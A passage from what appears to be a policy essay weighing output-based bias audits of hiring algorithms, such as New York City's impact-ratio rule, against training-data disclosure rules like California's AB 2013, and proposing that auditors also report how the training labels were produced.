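Output rules produce results that outsiders can compare and check. Gerchick and colleagues could combine 116 audits into one dataset and notice when a published selection rate did not match the applicant numbers beside it. Output rules also examine something closer to the harm, and they would catch a gap like the one in the hospital example, which arose from correct labels.

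Such a rule requires employers to have a yearly audit and to know applicants' race and sex, which many applicants do not disclose. It also gives employers a reason to improve the number by the easiest means. They can choose a favourable period of data or pool their records with those of other companies, as long as the summary explains the source.

Data rules can address the cause of a disparity and prevent it before anyone uses the model. A provider that has to justify its choice of label may notice that past callbacks are a poor measure of merit. However, judging whether a justification is adequate is much harder than checking a ratio, and two competent inspectors could disagree. The rules also create work for hospitals and data suppliers, which may have to keep records they now discard. Public disclosure can conflict with trade secrecy, an objection the AI company xAI raised when it sued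 California over AB 2013 in December 2025.

A law could combine the two kinds of audit at modest cost. New York City could require each bias auditor to report what outcome the tool was trained to predict, who recorded it, and whether anyone has checked a sample of those records by group. Employers would often have to get this information from the software vendor, which currently has no duty under the law to arrange an audit. The city would then have a reason to question a tool with an impact ratio of 1.00 if its training labels were past decisions by managers whom nobody had checked for bias.
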